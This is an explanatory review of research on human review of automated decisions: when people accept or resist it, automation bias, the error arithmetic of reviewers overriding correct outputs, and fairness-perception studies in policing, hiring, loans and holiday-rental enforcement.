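# Human review of automated decisions: why users resist it and when it helps

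## What human review is and who meets it

Human review means that a person checks an automated decision and has the power to change or stop it. The decision can come from an AI model or from a fixed rule programmed decades ago. Insurers, employers, hospitals and public offices use such systems to sort claims, applications and patients. Many rules and products make a person responsible for checking the results.

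Psychologists who study reactions to automated decisions have found resistance to the machine more often than resistance to human review. Still, a common complaint about human review is that users find it slow or intrusive and avoid it when they can. Whether people welcome human review and whether it improves decisions are separate questions that need separate evidence.

Human review, as defined here, requires the power to intervene. In 2020 Ofqual, a British exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but its members were not reviewers in this sense because they could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The case appears in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions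 handle personal data. The paper calls oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, and warns that adding a person does not guarantee one. The definition of review should not include that effect, since review would then be beneficial by definition.

### Forms of review

In an advisory arrangement, the system recommends and a person decides every case. For example, a shop's stock software suggests tomorrow's bread order, and the manager places or changes it. In a supervisory arrangement, the system decides and a person watches and may step in, as a driver does with cruise control. A reviewer overrides the system by replacing its output with another decision.

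Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the first kind of arrangement to a gate and the person in the second to a switch. If the person does nothing, the first arrangement produces no decision, while in the second the system's decision takes effect anyway.

"Human in the loop" usually means the gate, an arrangement in which no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it, but many writers use the phrase more loosely. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* applies it to any AI system that includes human feedback or intervention. Baum and Laux complain that it now covers both a worker who labels training data and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. One machine can also combine several forms of human involvement. In their example, a car waits for the driver to confirm a lane change, picks its own route unless the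 driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anybody to intervene.

Reviews also differ in timing. Some take place before a decision, as when a website's moderator reads a comment that a filter has flagged and decides whether to delete it. Others take place afterwards, as when a payroll manager goes through last month's automated expense refusals and reverses the mistaken ones. Others take place on request, as when a customer asks for a person to look again at a lost-parcel claim that a delivery company's software turned down.

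The EDPS considers review most consequential before an output takes effect, because a reviewer can still prevent harm. Periodic log checks come too late for that, though they can change how the system handles later cases. Review on request reaches only people who ask for it, and people do not always know that a decision about them was automated.

### Decision subjects, reviewers and system users

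Human review involves people in three roles. The decision subject is the person the system makes a decision about, such as a customer with a lost parcel. The reviewer checks the system's output. The system user works with the system for their own purposes, as a translator does when running a contract through translation software. The user is sometimes also the reviewer, as when the translator approves each sentence.

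A human reviewer may notice something about a person's circumstances that the form didn't ask about. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025) reports that patients often prefer a human doctor even where an AI system identifies skin cancer more accurately, because they feel that medical decisions require an understanding of their particular situation. Human review also means that another stranger reads about the person's illness or debt.

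Researchers usually study the views of people subject to a decision by asking them how fair the procedure seems. In *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021) reviewed 39 such studies, at least 23 of them from the United States. Some asked about the fairness of outcomes and others about the fairness of the process, which is usually judged by criteria such as consistency and the chance to have a decision revoked. Human review adds the chance to have a decision revoked but may make decisions less consistent, so there is no reason to expect it to raise fairness ratings everywhere.

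Reviewers have their own reasons to value the role and to be wary of it. It protects their professional judgment and lets them stop a decision they think is wrong. But the EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct, and that organisations can use a nominal human check to deflect accountability. The reviewer is then blamed for decisions they had little influence over.

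Human review protects the system's user against expensive mistakes, such as a mistranslated clause in a signed contract. It also interrupts the user, perhaps dozens of times a day, and if somebody else does the reviewing, the user no longer makes the final decision about their own work.

### Preferring the person, preferring the machine

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgment over an algorithm's, even when the algorithm is at least as accurate. The term comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*. In five studies, participants predicted how MBA students had fared or how US states ranked by airline passengers, then chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model or on a human forecaster, usually themselves. The model was more accurate in every study, and in the airline task the humans' error was nearly twice as large. Yet participants who had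 seen the model forecast, and sometimes miss, were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Seeing human mistakes did not reduce people's willingness to bet on the human as much.

Algorithm aversion is a mistake only where the algorithm performs better. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, point out that writers also use the term where nobody knows whether the human or the algorithm is more accurate, or where humans outperform the algorithm and users have good reason to prefer a human.

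Algorithm appreciation is the opposite preference, in which people favour an algorithm's judgment over an equally accurate human's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds, one pound off the true weight), and let them revise their guesses. Participants moved an average of 45% of the way towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm, compared with 30% when they believed it came from other people. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made the forecasters less accurate.

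The two findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues observe that in the earlier experiments, too, participants who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than the human. Seeing a model make mistakes turns people away from it, but their preference also depends on the kind of decision. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies by Xin Qin and colleagues, finds a modest preference for AI (0.27 standard deviations) where people think it more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Where either condition is not met, it finds a larger preference for humans (0.50 standard deviations).

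Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers consumer responses and finds an average preference for humans of only 0.21 standard deviations. Its detailed results, published as *Descriptive Statistics*, show a preference of 0.28 when the AI had extensive autonomy and 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when its autonomy was limited. The preference was 0.27 when the human alternative was an expert and disappeared when the human was not. These comparisons are across studies that may differ in other ways, which may explain part of the gap. Still, they suggest that people mind automation less when it leaves room for a person, and that those who prefer a human are thinking of a competent one.

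Acceptance is what people say about a system, such as how fair or welcome they find it, while uptake is what they do, such as choosing the system or leaving it switched on. The two can differ in either direction. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation of AI was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour. In the consumer data, the preference for humans was weaker in studies of actual behaviour (0.14) than in other studies (0.23), though chance could explain the difference. Only 21 of the 440 results in that dataset came from field settings, so most of what researchers know about these preferences comes from hypothetical choices and laboratory tasks.

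### Four grounds for resisting review

People who resist review may dislike being judged by a person, being interrupted, or losing control over the result, or they may distrust the reviewer's impartiality. These are hypotheses, and existing research supports them mostly by analogy.

Being judged by a person may be more uncomfortable than being processed by a machine. Chugunova and Sele (2020) report in *We and It*, a review of 118 experiments, that people disclose embarrassing information more readily to automated agents than to humans, and that reporting to a computer significantly increased disclosures of violence by a partner. If this is because people worry about how they look to others, telling them that a person will read their answers could make them less candid. However, the experiments compared responses to humans and automated agents, and did not give anyone the option of refusing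 a human reviewer.

Interruption mainly bothers the system's user. The EDPS quotes a warning from legal scholars that combining people and machines can produce "the worst of both worlds", with human slowness holding up a fast system. Repeated interruptions are worse because people who must approve many similar requests become less attentive, a decline called approval fatigue. The user is still interrupted, but the review no longer provides much of a check.

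The same scholars warn that human bias can undermine an algorithm's consistency. Someone who expects officials to be prejudiced could therefore prefer to leave the algorithm's decision alone. But an algorithm that learned from biased records can reproduce the bias, which gives the same person a reason to want a reviewer. When bias is the concern, whether people want human review depends on whether they distrust officials or the algorithm more.

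Control is the hardest of the four to define, because review can take it away or give it back. Sunstein and Gaffe list the desire for agency among the main causes of algorithm aversion, and Chugunova and Sele conclude that people accept support from algorithms, sometimes too much of it, but dislike handing over the decision entirely. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found people willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly, so a little influence may be enough. By this logic, a system user should welcome the power to override the algorithm and resent a supervisor who can override them. A decision subject who can ask for review regains a little influence over a result that would otherwise be final.

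### When review reduces errors

A reviewer who checks carelessly may add nothing. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output too readily, including when it is wrong. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, distinguish errors of commission, where someone acts on a bad recommendation without verifying it, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Mental overload makes both errors more likely. A system that is nearly always right does too, because people stop scrutinising it.

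The effect can be large even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced readers gave correct ratings 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The experimenters deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, so the figures do not predict error rates in a clinic.

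Reviewers can also make results worse by overriding correct outputs. The net gain from review is the number of errors they correct minus the number of correct outputs they override, weighed against cost and delay.

Suppose a hypothetical system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer checks them all and corrects 40 of the errors, but also overturns 5% of the 900 correct decisions, which adds 45 new errors. The total rises from 100 to 105. If the reviewer overturns only 1% of the correct decisions, that adds 9 errors and the total falls to 69.

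| Invented case | Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer spoils 5% of correct decisions | 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| Reviewer spoils 1% of correct decisions | 100 | 40 | 9 | 69 |
| Better system, reviewer spoils 1% | 20 | 8 | about 10 | about 22 |

The last row pairs the careful reviewer from the second row with a better system, which gets only 20 decisions in 1,000 wrong. The reviewer still catches 40% of the errors, but that is now only 8 decisions, and there are 980 correct decisions that the reviewer could wrongly change. Review is now slightly harmful, even though the reviewer is no worse than before.

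Let *e* be the share of automated decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer makes wrong. Review reduces the number of errors only if *s* is less than *ce*/(1 − *e*). If 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong and the reviewer corrects 40% of them, this limit is about 4.4%. If only 20 are wrong and the reviewer corrects the same share, it is about 0.8%.

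Review may not be worth the time even when it reduces errors. At three minutes a case, the careful reviewer in the second row spends 50 hours to remove 31 errors, or more than an hour and a half for each. That time is well spent if an error would deny somebody medical treatment, but not if it would misfile a newsletter. Errors also seldom do equal harm, which a simple count doesn't show. Wrongly reversing 45 refusals of a parcel refund costs the company some money, while wrongly reversing 45 cancer referrals may lead to deaths.

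## Fairness ratings in policing, school admission and refugee placement

Even where review reduces errors, the public may not want it. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked people to rate the fairness of decision procedures described in short written scenarios, known as vignettes, about three government decisions. In these scenarios, the police predict the risk of violent crime in different parts of a city, a school predicts whether applicants will graduate, and an immigration service predicts whether a refugee will find work in a particular place.

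The 1,598 participants were Americans recruited through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The sample had a larger share of men (63%) and of people with at least a four-year college degree (almost four in five) than the country as a whole. Each participant read all three scenarios, with the same level of human involvement in each.

There were four levels of human involvement. At one extreme, an official (or, for the school, an admissions board) analysed the case and decided without any algorithm. At the other, an algorithm analysed the case and made a decision that nobody could override. In the two levels between them, an algorithm supplied a prediction and a person had the final say. With high involvement, the person always did their own analysis before deciding. With low involvement, the person usually relied on the algorithm's analysis and only sometimes did their own.

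Participants rated each procedure from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair), without knowing how any case had turned out.

| Who decides | Policing | School admission | Refugee placement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Human with algorithm, high involvement | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Human with algorithm, low involvement | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
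| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

High involvement scored highest in every setting and full automation lowest, though only barely in policing. The overall gap between them was 0.56 points, or roughly a third of a standard deviation, which is clear but not large. Even full automation scored above the midpoint of 4.

The first row of the table covers officials who work without an algorithm and so have no automated output to review. The effect of human review is shown by comparing the two middle rows with the last one, full automation. The average rating was 0.56 points higher than for full automation when the reviewer always did their own analysis, and 0.20 points higher when the reviewer usually went along with the algorithm. Both differences are statistically significant across the three settings combined, but the smaller one is not significant in policing or refugee placement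 alone. Light review may add little or nothing, as in an experiment on holiday-rental enforcement where a supervising official made no difference.

The arrangement that participants thought fairest saves an agency no labour, because a person still analyses every case in full. Low human involvement does save labour, and participants rated it about as fair as a human working alone (chance could explain the difference of 0.05). Hermstrüwer and Langenbach conclude that people are fairly open to delegating part of the work, though in their low-involvement scenario a person could still reverse any decision.

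### Fairness and expected accuracy

People might call review fair simply because they expect it to catch mistakes. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked participants how accurate they thought each procedure's predictions were, again on a seven-point scale. High human involvement scored 5.20, low involvement 5.01, humans alone 4.90 and full automation 4.83. The last two scores do not differ reliably, although statistical models usually predict better than people do.

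The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the fairness gap these beliefs explain. The analysis splits an arrangement's effect on fairness ratings into an indirect part and a direct part. If an arrangement changes accuracy ratings by *a* points, and each extra point of accuracy goes with *b* extra points of fairness, the indirect part is *a* × *b*. The direct part is the difference in fairness ratings that remains between people who gave the same accuracy rating.

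Participants thought decisions with high human involvement were fairer than decisions by a human alone, and a considerable part of this effect arose because they expected the combination to be more accurate. Expected accuracy had no significant indirect effect when full automation was compared with a human alone, so participants seem to have disliked full automation for some reason other than the mistakes they expected from it.

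However, mediation analysis cannot establish which belief came first. Participants rated fairness before accuracy, and someone who has just called a procedure fair may then rate its accuracy generously.

An experiment can avoid this problem by stating the error rate. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. The researchers randomly varied six features, including who made the decision and whether the system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. This let them estimate how much each feature changed the chance that a participant would pick a system.

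Letting a human decide with the AI's suggestions, rather than having the AI decide alone, raised that chance by 28.7 percentage points. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points. The right to have a person re-examine a rejection (human review on request) raised it by 15.6 points, an explanation of the decision by 12.8, and an independent bias audit by 6.8.

Applicants valued re-examination about as much when the error rate was 30% as when it was 10%. If they had wanted it only to correct errors, they should have valued it more at the higher rate. However, the researchers did not tell participants how well re-examination worked, so some may have doubted that it would correct much.

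Another result suggests that people partly value having a human somewhere in the process, whether or not that human looks at their own case. In some of the imaginary systems, AI screened applicants first and a human chose among those who passed. This raised a system's chance of being selected by 25.7 points, almost as much as having a human decide every case. Yet no human would look at the applicants the AI screened out unless the system also offered re-examination.

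### Swiss opinion before and after ChatGPT

Both experiments used paid online participants at a single point in time. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) instead reports two surveys, one before and one after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, with samples weighted to match the adult population of Switzerland. The first had 1,514 respondents in January and February 2022, and the second had 1,488 in July and August 2023.

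The questionnaire covered seven decisions: detecting fake news on a social network, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, making a medical diagnosis, choosing a job applicant for interview, discontinuing a therapy and releasing a prisoner. For each one, respondents chose the way of deciding they thought was best. The table shows the share of responses each option received, averaged across the seven decisions.

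| Preferred way to decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 7.90% | 6.67% |
| AI decides, a human always checks and intervenes if necessary | 29.98% | 26.07% |
| A human decides, AI gives advice | 42.08% | 40.61% |
| Human only | 18.04% | 25.52% |
| Don't know | 2.00% | 1.14% |

The second and third rows describe human-AI collaboration, which is supervisory in the second row and advisory in the third. Their combined share fell from 72.06% to 66.68%. In a narrow sense, this is a loss of support for human review, because only these two options have a person working with an automated output.

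Support moved instead to "human only", which rose by more than seven percentage points. The share for "AI only" also fell slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. The three options that involve a person made up about 90% of answers in 2022 and 92% in 2023. Anyone who objects to human involvement in itself should choose "AI only", but fewer than one answer in twelve did so in either wave.

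Respondents wanted the most human control where a mistake could do the most harm. In 2023 about 40% wanted humans alone to make decisions such as releasing a prisoner or ending a therapy. Only about 3% thought it acceptable for AI to end a therapy without human oversight. Respondents wanted less human control over insurance premiums and loans, but even there they wanted more in 2023 than in 2022.

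Respondents also rated how acceptable it would be for AI to make each decision. The share of "not acceptable at all" ratings rose from 23.87% to 30.09%. Baumann and colleagues suspect that news about biased and unreliable language models contributed, but two surveys 17 months apart are not enough to isolate the cause. The second survey is more than three years old, so opinion may have changed again.

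### When people distrust the human

Resistance to human involvement is easier to find where people doubt the human decision-maker. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's policing scenario, participants rated an officer deciding alone no fairer than an algorithm deciding alone. The researchers suggest that repeated abuses of police authority, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had reduced trust in officers, but they did not test this. The police officer may also have rated lower than the school because a board made the school's decision, and a board may seem fairer than one person. This can't fully explain the police officer's lower rating, because the immigration officer also decided alone and still scored about half a point higher.

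Participants nevertheless wanted the police officer as a reviewer. Having an officer always do their own analysis raised the policing algorithm's fairness rating by 0.52 points, close to the gains of 0.59 in school admission and 0.58 in refugee placement.

The policing scenario differs more from the other two in how much the algorithm raised the human's fairness rating. Adding the algorithm's prediction to the police officer's own analysis raised it by 0.51 points, compared with 0.29 for the immigration officer and 0.14 for the school board. Perhaps participants thought the algorithm and the police officer could each check the other.

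Other studies link a preference for machines more directly to the bias people expect from humans. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that Black citizens were underrepresented in the local police. They also cite a survey by Marcinkowski and colleagues in which students considered an algorithm fairer and less biased than a university admissions committee, the opposite of what Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found for schools. *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* (Pethig and Kroenung, 2022) suggests that women may also turn to algorithms in the hope of a neutral evaluation, because they often experience bias from human decision-makers.

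*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022) tested whether the prospect of bias changes people's choices when money is at stake. The 362 participants came from a University of Hamburg subject pool and took part online. Most of them earned tokens from a coin toss (luck), a counting task (effort) and a reasoning puzzle (talent). The experimenters then paired these players. In some sessions, each player could choose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute the pair's tokens. The person was another participant, who received a flat fee and was told to be fair. The algorithm drew on 506 people's answers to an earlier survey about fair division. If the two players disagreed, the choice was made at random. Players did this six times with different partners.

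The experimenters also made favouritism possible. At the start, everyone chose between a painting by Klee and one by Kandinsky. In some sessions the players and the human decision-maker could see one another's choices, so the decision-maker might favour a player who had chosen the same painter. The algorithm never used this information.

Players picked the algorithm 63.25% of the time when the painting choices were hidden and 63.89% of the time when everyone could see them. Players who had reason to expect unfavourable treatment picked it only 64.63% of the time. Fear of a biased human therefore does not explain why players mostly chose the algorithm. But the test was mild, since people have much less to fear from a difference in taste over paintings than from racial or sexual prejudice.

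The players' later ratings did not match their choices. Players who could choose rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher for fairness on a seven-point scale, and were also more satisfied with them. An analysis of all sessions, however, found no clear difference in fairness ratings. The algorithm's problem was partly inconsistency. It treated each kind of token separately, and 12% of its decisions fitted no single principle of fairness, compared with 5% of the human ones. Players rated such decisions 1.38 points lower for fairness. Visible painting choices also lowered fairness ratings by about 0.3 points, but did not affect which decision-maker people chose.

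People's views of human decision-makers also depend on what they have just been thinking about. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment in which Florian Stoeckel and colleagues asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they thought they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring. Respondents answered once for decisions made by AI and once for decisions made by human recruiters, in random order.

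Respondents who considered AI first were more worried about discrimination by both AI and human recruiters than respondents who considered the recruiters first. The university's account gives no effect sizes, and with a sample this large even a small difference would be statistically detectable.

Comparing a human with an algorithm does not by itself test human review. Chugunova and Luhan's players chose between a human who would decide from scratch and an algorithm whose decision was final, and Stoeckel's respondents judged recruiters and AI separately. Neither study offered an automated decision that a person would check. Someone who would rather not leave a hiring decision to a recruiter might still want a recruiter to check a computer's rejection. A direct test would keep the algorithm the same, offer people a reviewer, and vary what they know about the reviewer's impartiality.

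Distrust could still carry over to review, because a reviewer decides which outputs to change and may do so unevenly. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, call it "selective adherence" when people follow algorithmic advice that fits a stereotype. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also cite work by Green and Chen on bail, in which people were more likely to depart from an algorithm's recommendation in ways that hurt Black defendants and helped white ones. Of the results in these studies, the policing ratings come closest to testing whether such fears lead people to refuse a reviewer. They do not show that people refuse one, at least in a sample of the general public.

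### Judging a procedure on paper

Vignettes let researchers change one feature of a procedure and keep everything else the same, which is rarely possible in a real public office. The MTurk participants noticed the difference between a reviewer who examines every case and one who mostly follows the algorithm's output. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked participants whether they would want each procedure for a decision about them personally and, separately, for the public, and found no apparent difference.

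How well such answers predict behaviour is less certain. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite earlier validation work in which vignette studies matched actual behaviour very well when they encouraged people to compare attributes. This supports the hiring experiment, whose participants compared two systems side by side, more than the fairness ratings, where each participant saw only one level of human involvement. The Exeter result suggests that a comparison could have changed the scores.

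The scenarios also left out most of what makes review unwelcome. Respondents didn't have to wait for a reviewer, pay for one, or let a stranger read their file. With no such drawbacks to consider, some of the Swiss respondents may have asked for a human check because it seemed the responsible answer. Wang and colleagues mention research by Lyons and others in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of review than about who the reviewer was, so people who say they want human review may change their minds if it takes a month.

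Studies can get closer to real use by having people go through a procedure. In *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026), 43 people used a self-service kiosk for public services while a hidden person played the part of the machine, a method called "Wizard of Oz". With so few participants, the study could probably detect only fairly large differences between arrangements.

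Vignettes also guarantee the quality of the review. Participants in the high-involvement group read that the official would always do their own analysis, and they had no reason to doubt it. In real decisions, people usually cannot tell whether the reviewer studied their file for an hour or approved it in seconds. Perceived fairness was 0.36 points higher with high involvement than with low involvement, and an agency could get that increase by promising careful review without providing it.

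## A supervising official in holiday-rental enforcement

Amsterdam restricts holiday lets because housing is scarce. Neighbours and rental platforms report suspected illegal lets, and in 2019 the city proposed an AI system to help enforcement staff choose which reports to pursue. The system would use records about the residents, the building and earlier housing cases to estimate the probability that a home was being let illegally. An official would then investigate and decide whether anyone had broken the rules. The pandemic delayed data collection, and by January 2024 the city had still not used the system.

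Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, used this proposal to study what decision subjects think of having a human in the process. They interviewed 21 people who let property, then ran an experiment with 223 online participants. In the version with a human, the official decided every case with the AI's advice, so the arrangement was advisory rather than supervisory. Adding a person made a large difference to perceived fairness, whereas two earlier experiments, on bank loans and on an online labour market, had found that it made none.

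### What property owners hoped for and feared

The interviewees let homes in six countries, mainly the Netherlands (9) and Spain (7), and a third of them knew little about AI. They read a made-up news story about the system and then a letter addressed to them by name that accused them of letting their home illegally. The letter was only a first warning, but it mentioned a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone.

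Most of the 21 participants were happy for AI to do the first screening. Twelve gave efficiency as the main reason to use it, and nine thought it could find patterns that humans miss. But 19 judged the decision-maker's competence by how much of the work the AI did alone, and eight expected officials to correct its errors. One pointed out that the city's databases might hold an old licence.

They also wanted somebody to talk to. Six said that an AI system could not consider an owner's circumstances or let the owner argue back. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by the same team, describes these wishes more fully. If they had to object to a decision, interviewees generally preferred a human reviewer, who could handle grey areas and answer more than the usual questions.

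The interviewees feared an indifferent or overpowering official. One dreaded a "nameless bureaucrat who doesn't really deal with my issue". A few described objecting as a fight in which the city had the advantage, because its staff understood the system and the procedures better than the owner. That advantage is greater over foreigners who don't know how the local administration works and over people who know little about AI. Many wanted an independent third party to mediate.

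Many also mentioned the burden of proving their innocence, which is especially hard for someone who has never let the home. They agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes was not their responsibility, and a few wanted compensation for the time they would lose to a false accusation. One wanted the city's employees to challenge the AI before any letter went out. Review on request starts only after the accusation has arrived, so it would not satisfy this wish.

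Some interviewees also worried about losing privacy. Nine judged the decision-maker's integrity partly by where its data came from. They accepted public records but objected to more intrusive sources, and one said they would question the use of camera footage recorded for another purpose. These worries were about the source of the data rather than the official who would read it.

### An official who decides every case

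Yurrita and colleagues recruited people for the experiment through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. All lived in the Global North, and they did not need to have rented out property. Each read about a municipality that used AI to deal with reports of illegal holiday rentals, and saw a diagram and a worked example of the process.

The researchers randomly varied three features. In the hybrid version, the AI screened the reported home, and a civil servant evaluated the output and used their own judgment to decide whether to send a warning. In the fully automated version, the AI's output alone determined whether a warning went out. The AI either checked the home against a set of rules or calculated a probability from weighted factors. Its data came from either a public register or a doorbell or street camera. Each participant saw one of the eight resulting versions.

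Participants then rated the decision-maker, meaning the whole arrangement and not just the official, on three qualities: ability (having the skills for the task), benevolence (goodwill towards the person affected) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles). Finally, they answered a single question about the fairness of the process. All the scales had seven points, from −3 to +3. The researchers had preregistered seven hypotheses, putting them on public record before collecting data.

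Adding the official raised all three ratings. Eta squared (η²), roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a feature accounts for, was 0.32 for ability, 0.24 for integrity and 0.18 for benevolence, all large effects by the usual standards of psychology. The effects on ability and benevolence confirmed preregistered hypotheses, while the effect on integrity came from an exploratory analysis.

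Benevolence ratings were poor even with the official, averaging −0.49 for the hybrid and −1.68 for full automation. Yurrita and colleagues suspect the ratings were low because people cannot take their business elsewhere when they deal with a public authority, or because a warning seemed too harsh whoever sent it.

The type of model and the source of the data had no measurable effect on integrity by themselves, although 20 of the 21 interviewees had judged integrity by the basis of the decision. In an exploratory analysis, the appeal of clear rules appeared to depend on where the data came from (*p* = 0.04). This evidence is weak because the researchers had set a threshold of 0.007 for their main tests to allow for testing seven hypotheses.

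### Why the official raised fairness ratings

Participants rated the process 1.25 points fairer when an official supervised it than when none did. This is more than twice the gain from thorough human involvement in the American vignettes on policing, school admission and refugee placement.

Yurrita and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of this gain the ratings of the decision-maker could explain. The indirect effect was 1.40 points through ability (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.77) and 1.23 points through integrity (0.94 to 1.51). Each is about as large as the whole gain. Among participants who gave the decision-maker the same ability rating, the official's presence made no clear further difference to perceived fairness, and the same was true among those who gave the same integrity rating.

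A supervising official helps to the extent that people see enforcement with an official as more competent and more honest. If they expected the official to be incompetent or corrupt, the official should add little. The researchers estimated the two indirect effects separately, so the effects overlap, and their sum would be more than twice the gain they are meant to explain.

In a model with all three qualities, each extra point of integrity went with 0.63 points more fairness, and each extra point of ability with 0.42. Benevolence made no reliable difference once the other two were accounted for. This is a little surprising, because people talked so much in the interviews about being heard. The ability questions may partly explain it. They covered adapting to changing conditions as well as processing data, so an official who bends a rule for an unusual case could score well on ability.

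As with the American vignettes, the mediation analysis cannot show which belief came first. In this study, participants answered 17 questions about the decision-maker before the one about fairness, and they may have carried a general good or bad impression from one question to the next. Yurrita and colleagues note that in studies of human managers, trust and perceived fairness influence each other.

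Opinions about the law also affected opinions about its enforcement. People rated integrity a quarter of a point higher for each extra point of agreement with the rental policy. Someone who thinks the city shouldn't regulate holiday lets may distrust even a careful official.

All of these ratings reflect participants' beliefs about a fictional official. Participants had no information about how many false accusations the official would prevent, and the experiment did not measure that number.

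### Two experiments in which a person made no difference

The same research group had run a similar experiment about a bank loan two years earlier. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues told 267 Prolific participants about a loan applicant called Kim, whom the bank refused in every version of the scenario. The versions differed in whether Kim received an explanation, whether Kim could appeal, whether the loan was for a house or a holiday, and whether a human took part in the original decision.

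A bank employee looked at the case and made the final decision only if the AI's confidence was low. Otherwise, the AI's decision went straight to the applicant. Participants did not learn whether anyone had looked at Kim's application.

Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair participants found the procedure (*F* = 0.004, *p* = 0.95). In a Bayesian analysis, the results were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. In exploratory analyses, participants rated the process with oversight slightly lower on consistency and lack of bias. In written comments on why they liked automation, 47 participants mentioned speed, and 39 thought an algorithm would help remove human bias.

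Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied a decision that participants believed was about them. They told 579 American workers on MTurk that the marketplace was testing an algorithm to award its "Master" qualification, which opens up tasks that often pay better. Each worker submitted an ID and was then told that they had passed or failed. The researchers had chosen the result at random, and told the workers so at the end.

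Some workers read that the algorithm made the final decision, while others read that MTurk staff then considered the algorithm's decision "on a case-by-case basis". Involving the staff raised fairness ratings by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, which chance could easily explain. Failing lowered the ratings by 1.04 points. The effect of involving staff was 0.42 points lower among workers who failed than among those who passed, though this difference was just short of statistical significance.

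| | Holiday rentals | Bank loan | MTurk qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 223 | 267 | 579 |
| The person's role | Decides every case with AI advice | Decides when the AI has low confidence | Considers the algorithm's decisions case by case |
| Who is affected | A property owner in the story | A loan applicant in the story | The participant |
| Features varied | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Effect on fairness | +1.25 points | None detected | +0.09 points, not significant |

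A third study, described by Yurrita and colleagues, had mixed results. Nagtegaal asked public employees how fair they found decisions by managers, some of whom evaluated an algorithm's output before deciding. For simple tasks, combining the manager with the algorithm could raise perceived fairness. For complex tasks, employees preferred the combination only when they compared it directly with a manager deciding alone, not when separate groups judged the two options.

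### Deciding with advice or only watching

Yurrita and colleagues suggest that their result differs from earlier ones because of the human's role. The official in their study had to make the decision, while most earlier studies described a person who monitored the system's decisions. Decision subjects may assume that an official who has to decide will think about the case, but that one who only monitors will let most decisions through.

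The loan experiment fits this explanation fairly well. In their written answers, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, whether or not their version already had some. Thirteen wanted a human to make the final decision every time. One wrote that "each application should be reviewed by a human". The researchers suspect that people think of a decision-maker as either human or not, and that they still count a system as not human if it makes the first prediction.

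But the bank employee decided the cases that reached them rather than only watching. Participants may have seen little benefit in this arrangement because too few cases reached the employee. If so, a bank could win people over by having its staff check more applications, without turning the AI into an adviser.

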